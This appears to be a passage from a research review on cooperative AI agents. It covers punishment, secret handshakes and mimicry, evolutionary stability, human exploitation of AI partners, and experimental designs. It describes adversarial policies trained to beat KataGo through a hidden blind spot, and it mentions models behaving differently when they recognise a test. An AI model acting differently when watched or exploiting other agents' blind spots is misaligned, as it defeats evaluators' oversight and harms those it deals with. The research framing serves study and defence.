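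*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the same game as the 16-city study, with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the main comparison, contributions in the last round were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. In Teo's human comparison data, they were about 12 tokens higher with punishment.

Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, two showed almost no pattern, and the largest model punished low contributors more. Revenge doesn't seem to explain who was punished, because agents punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next.

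Teo also varied the word for the same punishment, calling it a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". Both the targets and the contributions changed substantially with the wording, though no word consistently produced the most cooperation. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment". The conclusion that punishment brought no gain also depends slightly on the wording. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens, compared with 15.6 without punishment.

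This is weak evidence about current agents, because it comes from a single researcher's working draft and the models are small and old. The software recorded unreadable answers as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment is uncertain. Teo thinks the findings about targets need replication. The draft does show that developers can't assume an agent will punish the right targets just because it understands the rules.

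Models can follow instructions about whom to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) assigned strategies to eight Llama 3 agents that shared restaurant bills. Some agents ordered expensive meals until another agent punished them. Others ordered cheap meals, and some of these also punished agents that ordered expensive meals or failed to punish others. After each round, agents could copy strategies that earned more.

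The agents that began by ordering expensive meals disappeared when the researchers specified that punishment took 3 or 6 times as much from the target as from the punisher, but they took over when the model had to decide how large those losses were. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran only six simulations and call the results preliminary. They also did not assign any agents a strategy of ordering expensive meals and punishing those that ordered cheap ones, so the study leaves out the possibility that changed Rand and Nowak's results.

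An outsider might be a safer judge, because it has no rival in the group to weaken. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to judge how one stranger had divided $30 with another. Agents could accept the division and keep a $10 reward, or pay part of the reward to wipe out the first stranger's share. Their choices depended on how unfair the division was and how much they had to pay to punish it. The experiment didn't test whether the agents would remain impartial if one of the strangers could bribe them.

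### What decides whom punishment helps

A capability passes the gap test defined earlier if cooperators gain on exploiters when both have it. Suppose contributors in the four-player game put in all 20 tokens, free riders put in nothing, and every player gives 2 punishment points to each member of the other type. Without punishment, contributors are always 20 tokens behind free riders.

| Contributors | Free riders | Contributors' deficit without punishment | Contributors' deficit with punishment |
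|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 36 |

Punishment helps whichever side has more members. When the sides are equal in size, neither gains an advantage, as with some coercive skills, but everyone ends up 16 tokens poorer. Punishment is therefore a neutral capability. These figures leave out changes in behaviour. Punishment can lead free riders to contribute, as it did in Boston, but it can also discourage contributors. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the group's norms condemn free-riding and protect contributors.

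The result also depends on accurate information. Suppose players contribute either everything or nothing, and a group fines anyone whose record shows no contribution. Contributing everything costs a player 12 tokens, so a fine of 15 is enough if the records are always right. If a fraction e of records are wrong, the fine makes free-riding 15(1 − 2e) tokens less attractive, which is more than 12 only if e is below 10%. A fine of 30 would work with up to 30% of records wrong. But if 20% were wrong, contributors would lose an average of 6 tokens each to mistaken fines, half of what they gain from full cooperation.

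Restricting who can be punished can give cooperators an advantage even when they are outnumbered. If agents can punish only those who contributed less than they did, an agent that contributes nothing can't punish anyone. In the last row of the table, the single contributor could then spend 6 tokens to take 6 from each of the three free riders. It would still be behind, but by 20 tokens instead of 36, and the free riders would have a reason to start contributing. A funder who wants punishment to favour cooperators should therefore support reliable records of contributions and enforceable limits on who can be punished before making agents better at punishing.

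## Whether exploiters catch up

Reliable records and limits on punishment help cooperators against free riders who behave as they do now. But once these measures work, exploiters have a reason to change, for example by forging records. This counter-adaptation can erode an advantage that looked large at first.

In the recognition example, cooperators who judged partners with 90% accuracy averaged 0.85 and exploiters averaged 0.15. Suppose exploiters can use a disguise that cuts this accuracy to 60%. Cooperators then average 0.40, and exploiters average 0.60 minus the payoff they give up to use it.

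| Price of the disguise | Do exploiters buy it? | Cooperators' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | Yes | −0.10 |

An evaluator who tested only undisguised exploiters would measure a lead of 0.70 in all three cases. The lead that matters in the long run is the one that remains after exploiters have made their best response.

### Strategies that resist every newcomer

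Evolutionary game theory has a strict standard for an advantage that lasts. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no other strategy can spread from small beginnings. Let u(S, M) be the payoff of an agent using S against an agent using M. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, either

u(S, S) > u(M, S),

or u(S, S) = u(M, S) and u(S, M) > u(M, M).

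The first condition is about how newcomers do against the existing population, which they meet most of the time. The second breaks ties based on their rarer meetings with other newcomers.

The next table gives total payoffs in the donation game when each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that relationships last ten rounds on average.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against an agent that always helps | Against an agent that never helps |
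|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Always helps** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Never helps** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Exploiters can't invade a population that plays tit-for-tat, because they get 3 while everyone else gets 20. But agents that always help do just as well there as tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat meets neither condition. Agents that always help can then become common by chance. Once they make up more than 63% of the population, a new exploiter averages more than 20 and starts to spread.

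This is an indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that no strategy resists every such invasion when enough further rounds are likely. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, had already argued that no pure strategy, one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable.

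Some situations never arise while everyone uses the same strategy. Tit-for-tat players never see each other refuse, so a newcomer that would react differently to a refusal behaves just like them. Tit-for-two-tats, which withholds help only after two refusals in a row, is one such newcomer. The two strategies fare differently once a few "suspicious" agents arrive, which refuse in the first round and then copy their partner. Tit-for-tat and a suspicious agent keep taking turns refusing, and tit-for-tat earns about 9, while tit-for-two-tats forgives the first refusal and earns 17. Tit-for-two-tats therefore gains on tit-for-tat as long as suspicious agents keep arriving. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes that Boyd and Lorberbaum's result requires newcomers of more than one kind.

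Exploiters can be displaced too. Suspicious agents never help each other, so they can spread by chance among agents that never help anyone. An agent that helps in its first two rounds and then copies its partner can then establish cooperation with the suspicious agents. In simulations reported in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, populations of 512 and 1,024 agents repeatedly moved between cooperation and defection.

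*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if agents sometimes act by mistake, provided the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes make every situation arise occasionally, so a newcomer's differences eventually affect how it acts. However, both a modified tit-for-tat and never helping qualify, so this kind of stability doesn't favour cooperators. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) finds that never helping is the only evolutionarily stable strategy if complexity even slightly lowers a strategy's payoff.

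Claims of robustness also depend on which invaders the researchers considered. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) proves that cooperation based on simple records can resist small groups of invaders, but only those that use other versions of the same basic strategy, including one that always defects. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) changed the assumptions about which new strategies can arise from existing ones and found less cooperation than in earlier models.

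Cooperative capabilities are therefore better judged by how cooperators are likely to lose their advantage and how quickly they can recover it. Requiring permanent stability would be too strict.

### Copying the secret handshake

Mimicry can erase an advantage. In a population of exploiters, a few newcomers might give a secret signal and help only those who return it. If 10% of agents do this, they average 0.2 in single rounds of the donation game while everyone else gets 0, so they spread. But an agent that learns the signal and never helps averages 0.3, so mimics spread in turn.

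Arthur Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* introduced this "secret handshake" and concluded that it can produce cooperation in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma only temporarily. In a coordination game, the improvement can last. If everyone keeps left in a corridor but keeping right would be better for all, agents with a handshake can keep right with each other and left with everyone else. A mimic gains nothing by giving the signal and then keeping left, because it would end up blocked.

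Cooperators can also invent a new handshake after exploiters learn the old one. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that play can cycle between cooperation and defection as this happens. When new strategies appear extremely rarely, cooperation occurs half the time on average, although in the version published in 2001 they claim only "a positive fraction of the time". In their simulations, cooperation could last a long time, especially when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection.

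Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, worked out when cooperators win this race. In their model, every agent has a visible tag, and cooperators help anyone with the same tag. Agents switch between cooperating and defecting at rate u if they keep their tag, and at rate v if they change tag at the same time. If helping gives the recipient b and takes k from the helper, cooperators are the more common type on average when

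b/k > 1 + 2u/v.

In the donation game b/k is 3, so u must be smaller than v, which roughly means that cooperators must find new tags faster than exploiters discover the current one. If all combinations of tag and behaviour are equally likely to arise, the condition becomes b/k > (n + 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of tags. Two tags are not quite enough in the donation game, because b/k would have to exceed 3, but three are. If b/k were only 1.5, cooperators would need at least six tags.

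The formula may be too optimistic for AI agents because it assumes that new strategies are rare, so that a new tag is usually free of exploiters when cooperators adopt it. Traulsen and Nowak point out that cooperators can't escape exploiters by changing tags in a very large population where some exploiters always carry each tag. Software exploiters could easily run thousands of copies and try every tag at once. They can also copy a tag without changing anything else about themselves, which raises u relative to v.

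Mimics can be present even when cooperation looks secure. In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) simulated populations in which cooperators punished defectors and mimics tried to trick their partners into cooperating. Mimics cooperated when their partner was good enough at spotting them. Cooperation stayed high, but not because genuine cooperators had replaced the mimics. Goodman concludes that cooperation may sometimes persist only because free riders have no opportunity to defect.

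People can behave the same way. Goodman describes an experiment in which players decided how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. When players could give up 10% of the sum to leave without the stranger ever knowing about the game, just under half did so and kept the rest. An evaluator who had seen only the usual version of the game would have overestimated how many players wanted to share.

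### Vigilance that no longer pays

Cooperators can also lose an advantage by letting it lapse. Tit-for-tat has to keep track of what its partner did, whereas an agent that always helps does not. In the earlier table, tit-for-tat loses 9 less than that agent to each exploiter it meets. If keeping track lowers its payoff by 0.45 per relationship, it is worthwhile only while more than 5% of partners are exploiters. When exploiters become rarer than that, agents that always help do better than tit-for-tat, and eventually there are enough of them for exploiters to return.

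Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found this cycle in a model with the same three strategies. The population moved from never helping to tit-for-tat, then to always helping, and back to never helping, but it could spend almost all of its time near tit-for-tat. A few reciprocators who appear by chance can be enough to displace a small population of exploiters. In the table's example, ignoring the cost of keeping track, tit-for-tat does better than never helping once it makes up more than one eighteenth (about 6%) of the population.

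Exploiters may not take over if agents sometimes switch strategy at random. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) modelled a very large population and found that exploiters took over completely if tit-for-tat had any extra cost and there was no random switching. Allowing even one kind of random switch, such as from tit-for-tat to always helping, could produce lasting cycles with substantial cooperation, but only for some combinations of cost and switching rate. Even then, a population that began too close to pure defection could stay there.

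A steady supply of new exploiters might even help cooperators by keeping vigilance worthwhile. This may partly explain why *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* found that mutation made cooperation more robust against harmless newcomers. Companies do something similar when they send their staff fake scam emails. Developers could test deployed agents with fake exploiters, as long as the agent's owner lost something when the agent failed.

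Vigilance can disappear even while exploiters are common. *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Cetin and Bingol, 2018) describes a model in which 100 agents refuse to play with partners they remember as defectors. Each agent inherits a tendency to defect and a limit on how many partners it can remember. With standard payoffs, where the lowest is 0, the memory limit shrank over the generations whether or not defection was common, and defectors then took over.

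Memory had a hidden drawback in this model. Even mutual defection earned 1 point, so an agent gave up points by refusing to play, and it sometimes shunned a cooperator after an unlucky start. When Cetin and Bingol changed the payoffs so that agents lost points from both mutual defection and being cheated, memory grew and protected cooperation, although defection returned if the losses were extreme. They call the first case an absence of "threat", referring to the payoffs rather than the number of exploiters. These results suggest that agents keep their defences only if being without them hurts, which may not be true of an AI agent whose owner never learns that someone has cheated it.

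### Opponents that train against a fixed target

Exploiters who can get a copy of an agent, or talk to it as often as they like, can search for a weakness instead of waiting for one to appear by chance.

The best-known demonstration comes from the board game go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to play against a fixed version of KataGo, which was far stronger than any human player. Their programs won more than 97% of games without being good at go. The most effective trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, because KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. It also worked against other leading go programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer.

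In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on examples of the trick, trained it against a series of new attackers, and tried a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

Go is a game of pure conflict, and in the attacks on KataGo the target couldn't refuse to play. A cooperator can limit how much it stakes on a stranger, and can leave after being cheated. Developers may also only need to make searching for exploits unprofitable. Suppose finding a trick costs an exploiter 30,000, and the trick then earns 3 from each of 1,000 victims a day. The exploiter profits only if the trick works for more than ten days. A developer who reliably fixed such flaws within a week would remove the incentive to search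 for them, even if every new version had new flaws.

Variety among agents might help too. If the victims were spread evenly over ten different models and each model needed its own trick, the exploiter would need 100 days to recover its costs. But the go result suggests that one trick may work on several models.

### People and cooperative machines

Cooperative AI agents also deal with people, some of whom are willing to take advantage of them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from an earlier experiment in the United States. In one game, the first player could take a safe 30 points for each player or trust the second player, who could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player. The AI players cooperated as often as people in the same role.

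| Second players who returned trust | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The difference in Japan was not statistically significant. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 choices, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but a direct comparison confirmed that the difference was smaller in Japan than in the United States. People in both countries expected AI partners to be fairly cooperative, so Americans weren't simply protecting themselves. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

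These rates determine whether an AI agent should trust people. On average, trusting earns 70 points times the chance that the person returns the trust, or about 24 points with the Americans and 39 with the Japanese. The safe option earns 30, so an agent that trusts would do worse than the safe option with the Americans and better with the Japanese.

Each person played only once, so the experiment measures how people treat AI agents at first, not how they adapt to them. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) models adaptation directly. In its model, groups of six had to make enough contributions to avoid a disaster. If they fell short, every member lost everything with a probability of up to 90%. Some members were machines with fixed behaviour, while the others represented people and copied whoever did best.

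In a group that needs three contributions, each member starts with 1 unit and can contribute 0.1 of it. If three machines always contribute, a person keeps 0.9 by contributing and 1 by refusing. If the machines never contribute, all three people must do so for the group to reach its target, and anyone who refuses keeps only 0.1 on average. Terrucha and colleagues found that people contributed less as the machines became more cooperative, especially when the risk was high. The exception was a group that needed five contributions, where adding many cooperative machines put the target within reach and made people contribute more.

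In this model, the machines still prevent the disaster despite the free riders, but the machines' owners pay for it. The group is also in danger if the machines fail, because its human members have stopped contributing. Terrucha and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three of the six members were AI agents that had avoided the disaster in earlier groups. The mixed groups avoided the disaster no more often than all-human ones, and their human members kept more money.

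Other evidence is more encouraging. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on repeated dilemmas in which players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more selfish people. It also describes models in which a small share of unconditional cooperators is enough to do this, though the benefit depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs, as it did with the Samaritan agents described earlier.

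### What makes an advantage last

Cooperators keep their advantage longer if the signal that identifies them is hard only for imitators to produce. A secret handshake fails this test, because a mimic can produce it as easily as a cooperator can. Traulsen and Nowak give a biological example that passes. In one species of social amoeba, single genes control both the tag and the helping behaviour, so an amoeba can't have the tag without helping. The refundable deposit described earlier works similarly for AI agents, because it both identifies an agent as trustworthy and gives it a reason to cooperate.

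Defenders also benefit if they can update faster than exploiters can search for weaknesses. This favours agents whose developers hear about fraud quickly and can change every copy at once. However, adapting quickly can also be a weakness. In the simulations of hosts and symbionts mentioned earlier, the side that adapted faster gave in to extortion. An agent should therefore fix flaws quickly while remaining slow to accept worse terms.

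An advantage lasts longer if it doesn't depend on secrecy. A screening method that works only while exploiters don't know about it can fail as soon as someone publishes or steals it. A deposit, or a convention that nobody gains by breaking, still works when everyone knows the rules. This matters especially to research funders, who usually want the work they pay for to be public.

### Whether a temporary advantage is enough

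A capability that exploiters will eventually overcome may still be worth promoting if it protects cooperators through a critical period, as a quarantine does when it holds until a vaccine is ready. For AI agents, that period might be the years before reliable identity records and deposit services are widely available.

The case for promoting a capability is strongest when a temporary advantage takes cooperators past the point where they need it. In the ten-round donation game, tit-for-tat players who make up 2% of a population of exploiters average −0.58, while the exploiters average 0.06. A secret handshake would let the tit-for-tat players help only each other and average 0.40, so they would spread. Once they passed 6% of the population, they would do better than exploiters even without the handshake, so it would no longer matter if exploiters copied it. *Efficiency in evolutionary games*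 suggests that handshakes make the evolution of cooperation inevitable in the end in the repeated game. Later work on indirect invasion suggests that cooperation, once evolved, is not permanent.

If there is no such point, a temporary advantage may only postpone the losses or add to them. A screening tool might save cooperators 10 units a month for a year. If exploiters then learned to use it to pick victims and took an extra 5 units a month, the gain would be gone after two more years. Cooperators might also have dropped other precautions while the tool worked. Patient exploiters, like Goodman's mimics, can cooperate throughout the critical period and defect once the protection fails.

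The advantage also has to last long enough, and how long it will last is hard to predict. On Freelancer.com, tailored proposals began to lose their value as a signal within a month after an AI writing tool arrived. Better institutions might take years to build, and a signal that fragile would not protect anyone for that long, so a funder who relies on a temporary advantage should fund its replacement at the same time.

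## How to test whether a capability helps cooperators more

Most of the payoff differences between cooperators and exploiters in the earlier examples were calculated from formulas. To find out whether a real capability helps cooperators more, researchers have to measure payoffs in an experiment. If the capability is a tool for reading contracts, a suitable experiment has four arms: nobody has the tool, only cooperators have it, only exploiters have it, or everybody has it. The models, games and number of rounds are the same in every arm.

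The average payoffs below are invented. Half of the agents are cooperators. The last column is the total gain or loss to outsiders divided by the number of agents, so that it can be added to the agents' own average.

| Who has the tool | Cooperator | Exploiter | Outsiders, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperators only | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| Exploiters only | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| Everybody | 7 | 6 | −3 |

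Each of the four tests defined earlier uses a different comparison.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | What each side gains by having the tool alone | Cooperators gain 3 and exploiters gain 4, so it fails |
| Gap | Cooperators' lead when nobody has the tool and when everybody does | The lead rises from −1 to 1, so it passes |
| Welfare | Total payoff when nobody has the tool and when everybody does | The total falls from 4.5 to 3.5 per agent, so it fails |
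| Share | The eventual share of cooperators when nobody has the tool and when everybody does | Researchers have to let agents copy each other and see what happens |

The gap test needs only two of the arms, but the other two, where only one side has the tool, show what happens while access is unequal. If exploiters get this tool first, cooperators' payoff drops from 4 to 2. The one-sided arms also help explain how the tool benefits cooperators. It is worth 5 to them when exploiters already have it and 3 when exploiters don't, which suggests that it works partly as a defence.

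### Varying the population, the exploiters and the outsiders

Testing only one population mix can mislead, because a capability may let cooperators take over only if they start as a large enough share of the population, as in the recognition example. Researchers should therefore repeat the arms with cooperators as a small minority, half of the population and a large majority.

Exploiters also need time to adapt in every arm, including the one without the contract tool. Suppose that after retraining, exploiters lead by 4 when nobody has the tool and by 3 when everybody has it. The tool then helps cooperators by 1. If we instead compared the lead of 3 with the lead of 1 that exploiters had without the tool before retraining, we would wrongly conclude that the tool harms cooperators.

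Outsiders are easy to leave out because they take no part in the game. In the invented table, the agents gain an average of 2 when everybody has the tool, and welfare falls only because outsiders lose 3. For pricing agents, researchers can use demand for the product to calculate customers' losses. In other settings, they may have to add the affected people to the simulation.

These tests take many runs because agents in the same run influence each other, so 50 agents in one run don't count as 50 independent observations. If cooperators' lead varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4, researchers need about 63 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2 in the lead, and about 250 for a change of 1.

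### Melting Pot and its contest

Melting Pot, a test suite for groups of AI agents, already tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Each of its more than 250 scenarios places the agents under test in one of over 50 simulated worlds with "background" agents supplied by the suite. The score is the average payoff of the agents under test. It excludes what the background agents earn, so an agent can score well by taking advantage of them.

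*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams entered agents and the organisers tested them on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicate demands and those that were not associated with lower scores, leaving seven.

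They then estimated how likely each entry was to have the ability that each demand called for, along with a "base chance" that describes how well the entry did when a demand was absent. In their model, an entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one per demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and the base chance if it doesn't. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.48 in a scenario with no demands and 0.32 in one that demands only reciprocity.

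The highest-scoring entries had much higher base chances of success, so they did best where cooperation was not required. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used hard-coded rules tailored to particular worlds. A funder who picked the contest's top agents as the best cooperators could therefore have been wrong.

The profiles are rough. The demands for teaching and for sanctioning occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so an entry that seems good at teaching may instead be good at sanctioning. Tešić and colleagues also compared finished agents that differed in many ways, so the profiles can't show what would happen if one of those agents gained or lost an ability. Researchers could still use the suite for a four-arm experiment by switching one capability on and off and recording the background agents' payoffs too.

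### Telling ability apart from goals

The four arms are informative only if the tool changes what agents can do without changing their goals. Sourbut and colleagues offer separate measures of alignment and capability for delegation games, in which each AI agent acts for a human principal. Alignment depends on how similar two parties' preferences are, and capability depends on how well agents play the game given those preferences. Each has an individual and a collective version. Sourbut and colleagues proved that any one of these four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

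An agent's individual capability measures where its payoff falls between those of its worst and best replies to what the others do. If the worst reply earns 2, the best earns 10 and the agent gets 8, its capability is 0.75. Collective capability measures how much better a group does than it would through selfish play. In the donation game, selfish agents get 0 each and full cooperation gives them 2 each, so a group of fully capable individuals who average 1.5 would have a collective capability of 0.75.

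These measures require knowing what each agent wants. In a single round of the donation game, an evaluator who assumed that all agents were selfish would score an exploiter's capability as 1 and a generous helper's as 0. But if the helper cares equally about both payoffs, helping is worth 2 to it and declining is worth 0, so its capability is 1.

Capability is also hard to infer from behaviour. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability. To judge how capable agents are, an observer has to know what else they could have achieved, which agents of fixed ability may never reveal. An observer who sees agents only in a group also can't tell how well each would do alone. An experiment that changes a capability avoids part of this problem.

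The collective measure depends on the total payoff, so it can't show asymmetric benefit by itself. A group in which exploiters take most of the gains can score as highly as one that shares them equally.

### Reasoning models in mixed groups

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) varied both a capability and the composition of groups. They first had GPT-4o play a public goods game in groups of four, where each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pot that the game doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. When they made it reason in 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in 33%.

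They then compared five pairs of models, with and without built-in reasoning, in six games. The table shows how often the models cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 100 trials each.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% |
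| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 0% |

Finally, groups of four agents played the public goods game for ten rounds. The number of o1 agents ranged from zero to four, the rest were GPT-4o agents, and there were 100 runs of each mix. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. Earnings fell with each o1 agent added. Within mixed groups, o1 agents tended to earn more than GPT-4o agents, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on their contributions. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

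Reasoning therefore seems to help the agent that has it but harm the group. But this does not yet test asymmetric benefit, because the agents that could reason were also the ones that free-rode. The mixed groups resemble the exploiters-only arm, with no reasoning cooperators or non-reasoning free riders.

In the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated and the DeepSeek models almost never did, with or without reasoning. Researchers could therefore fill the gaps by using Claude as the cooperator and DeepSeek as the exploiter, and switching reasoning on or off for each. The two families differ in other ways, but those differences would be present in all four arms. Newer models may not show this contrast, since *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defected in single rounds whether or not they reasoned.

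### When a new capability changes an agent's behaviour

In most of these model pairs, reasoning changed the tendency to cooperate as well as the ability to plan. It also changed how often the models punished, though not always in the same direction. When one player took points from another, o1 gave up points to punish the taker in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, however, punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

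Memory can have a similar effect. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds language models could see. Without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in essentially every round, however many past rounds they saw. For GPT-OSS-20B, giving cooperators a longer memory might leave few cooperators to study.

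Researchers then have to decide whether an agent that changes its behaviour still counts as a cooperator. Suppose five cooperators earn 4 each. After they get a new capability, two start free-riding and earn 9, while the other three still earn 4. If researchers keep the original labels, cooperators seem to have gained, because the five now average 6. If they relabel the two as free-riders, the three remaining cooperators have gained nothing. Reporting both figures, along with the number of agents that switched, would prevent either figure from misleading readers.

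The instructions or training used to give an agent a capability can affect its results even without the capability, so a good control is an agent given similar training that leaves the capability out. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) included such a control when it trained a small model in theory of mind. The model trained on GPT-5.2's negotiating moves and its reasoning about the other side, while the comparison model trained on the moves alone. The theory-of-mind training led to better negotiating results, so the improvement probably didn't come only from copying a stronger model's moves. This is a careful measurement of what an agent's owner gains, but a test of asymmetric benefit would also need to measure how much the training helped a deceitful negotiator.

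### Assigned roles and real dispositions

Researchers often create cooperators and exploiters by telling a model which to be. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method in a design close to the four arms. Two agents, each given a greedy, fair or selfless role, had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10. The agents used one of four kinds of reasoning or none. There were 2,700 games across six models. The 45 combinations of roles and reasoning don't seem to include games in which only one agent reasoned about the other, so they correspond to the nobody and everybody arms.

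The main measure was how closely agents followed human norms for their roles, which doesn't show whom the reasoning helped. The greedy role is also closer to a hard bargainer than to an exploiter, because the agent openly asks for most of the money.

The greedy agents chose a strategy labelled as greedy in 896 of 899 opening proposals, but on average they ended up with 60–64% of the money, below the 70% that the researchers had set as the norm for greedy proposers. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training the models to be cooperative made them less greedy, but they didn't compare these models with ones that lacked such training.

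A capability would look safer than it is if the exploiters in the test didn't try hard to exploit. In the invented table, exploiters gained 4 from having the contract tool alone and cooperators gained 3. If the test used agents that only pretended to be exploiters and they gained 2, the tool would seem to pass the gain test because cooperators gained more.

Assigned roles can also exaggerate the behavior they represent. In the society simulated in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish agents did badly in every setting and cooperative ones survived most reliably. When resources were scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other because they expected each other to be a threat. This comparison resembles the share test, but a competent exploiter would probably cooperate until cheating was to its advantage, and might survive much better.

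Researchers can instead choose agents by how they behave without an assigned role. They could screen for cooperators with the tasks in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where an agent loses nothing by sharing, so a failure to share is unlikely to be a strategic response to a dilemma. Passing this screen doesn't prove that an agent will help when helping lowers its own payoff, so researchers would need a second screen to test that. They could produce exploiters by training agents to maximise their own payoffs against cooperators, which would also supply the retrained exploiters that the design needs.

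### Testing one property at a time

Some cooperative AI researchers have proposed testing single properties of agents instead of watching agents play whole social dilemmas. A property might be the ability to judge whether a partner is trustworthy, or the tendency to keep promises when breaking them would benefit the agent.

Results from standard dilemmas can be misleading because language models react to wording that has no effect on payoffs, as they did when the word for a punishment changed. The classic games also appear in their training data. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the public goods game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from the research literature that cooperation is the best choice in the repeated version.

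Current agents may also pursue their goals too weakly for the results to mean much. If an agent cooperates because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by cheating, a more capable successor may cheat. Finally, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a textbook dilemma is easy to recognise. More complicated scenarios would be harder to recognise but would also make it harder to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

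A single property is easier to test in many different tasks, some of which can look like ordinary work. Researchers can also change one detail at a time. *Mind or Message?* (2026) did this with 160 negotiations between language-model agents. The agents almost always reached a deal, so counting deals would have made them look like excellent cooperators. But they lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and in 76.6% of deals they missed the issue on which their interests coincided perfectly. The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked 2,880 questions about them, changing one factor each time. When a model's own stake changed, its view of what its partner wanted shifted too, even though nothing about the partner had changed. Changing the tone of the messages had much less effect.

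Property tests can't replace the four arms, because they show what an agent can do and not who benefits from it, but they can make the arms more informative. If a property test shows that agents recognise cooperators 90% of the time, the earlier recognition model predicts a lead of 0.70 for cooperators. A measured lead of only 0.20 would mean the model is missing something important, such as disguise. The approach also depends on choosing the right properties, many of which overlap. For example, an agent's ability to make itself believed depends partly on how well it understands its audience.

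### Generating games automatically

A capability that helps cooperators in one game may not do so in others, so researchers need to test it in many games. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a tool that builds them. A user describes a behaviour in plain language, and the tool picks or invents games in which that behaviour might be useful. It can then change the rules, the opponents or the information the tested model sees. For example, it can program a partner to be unusually trusting.

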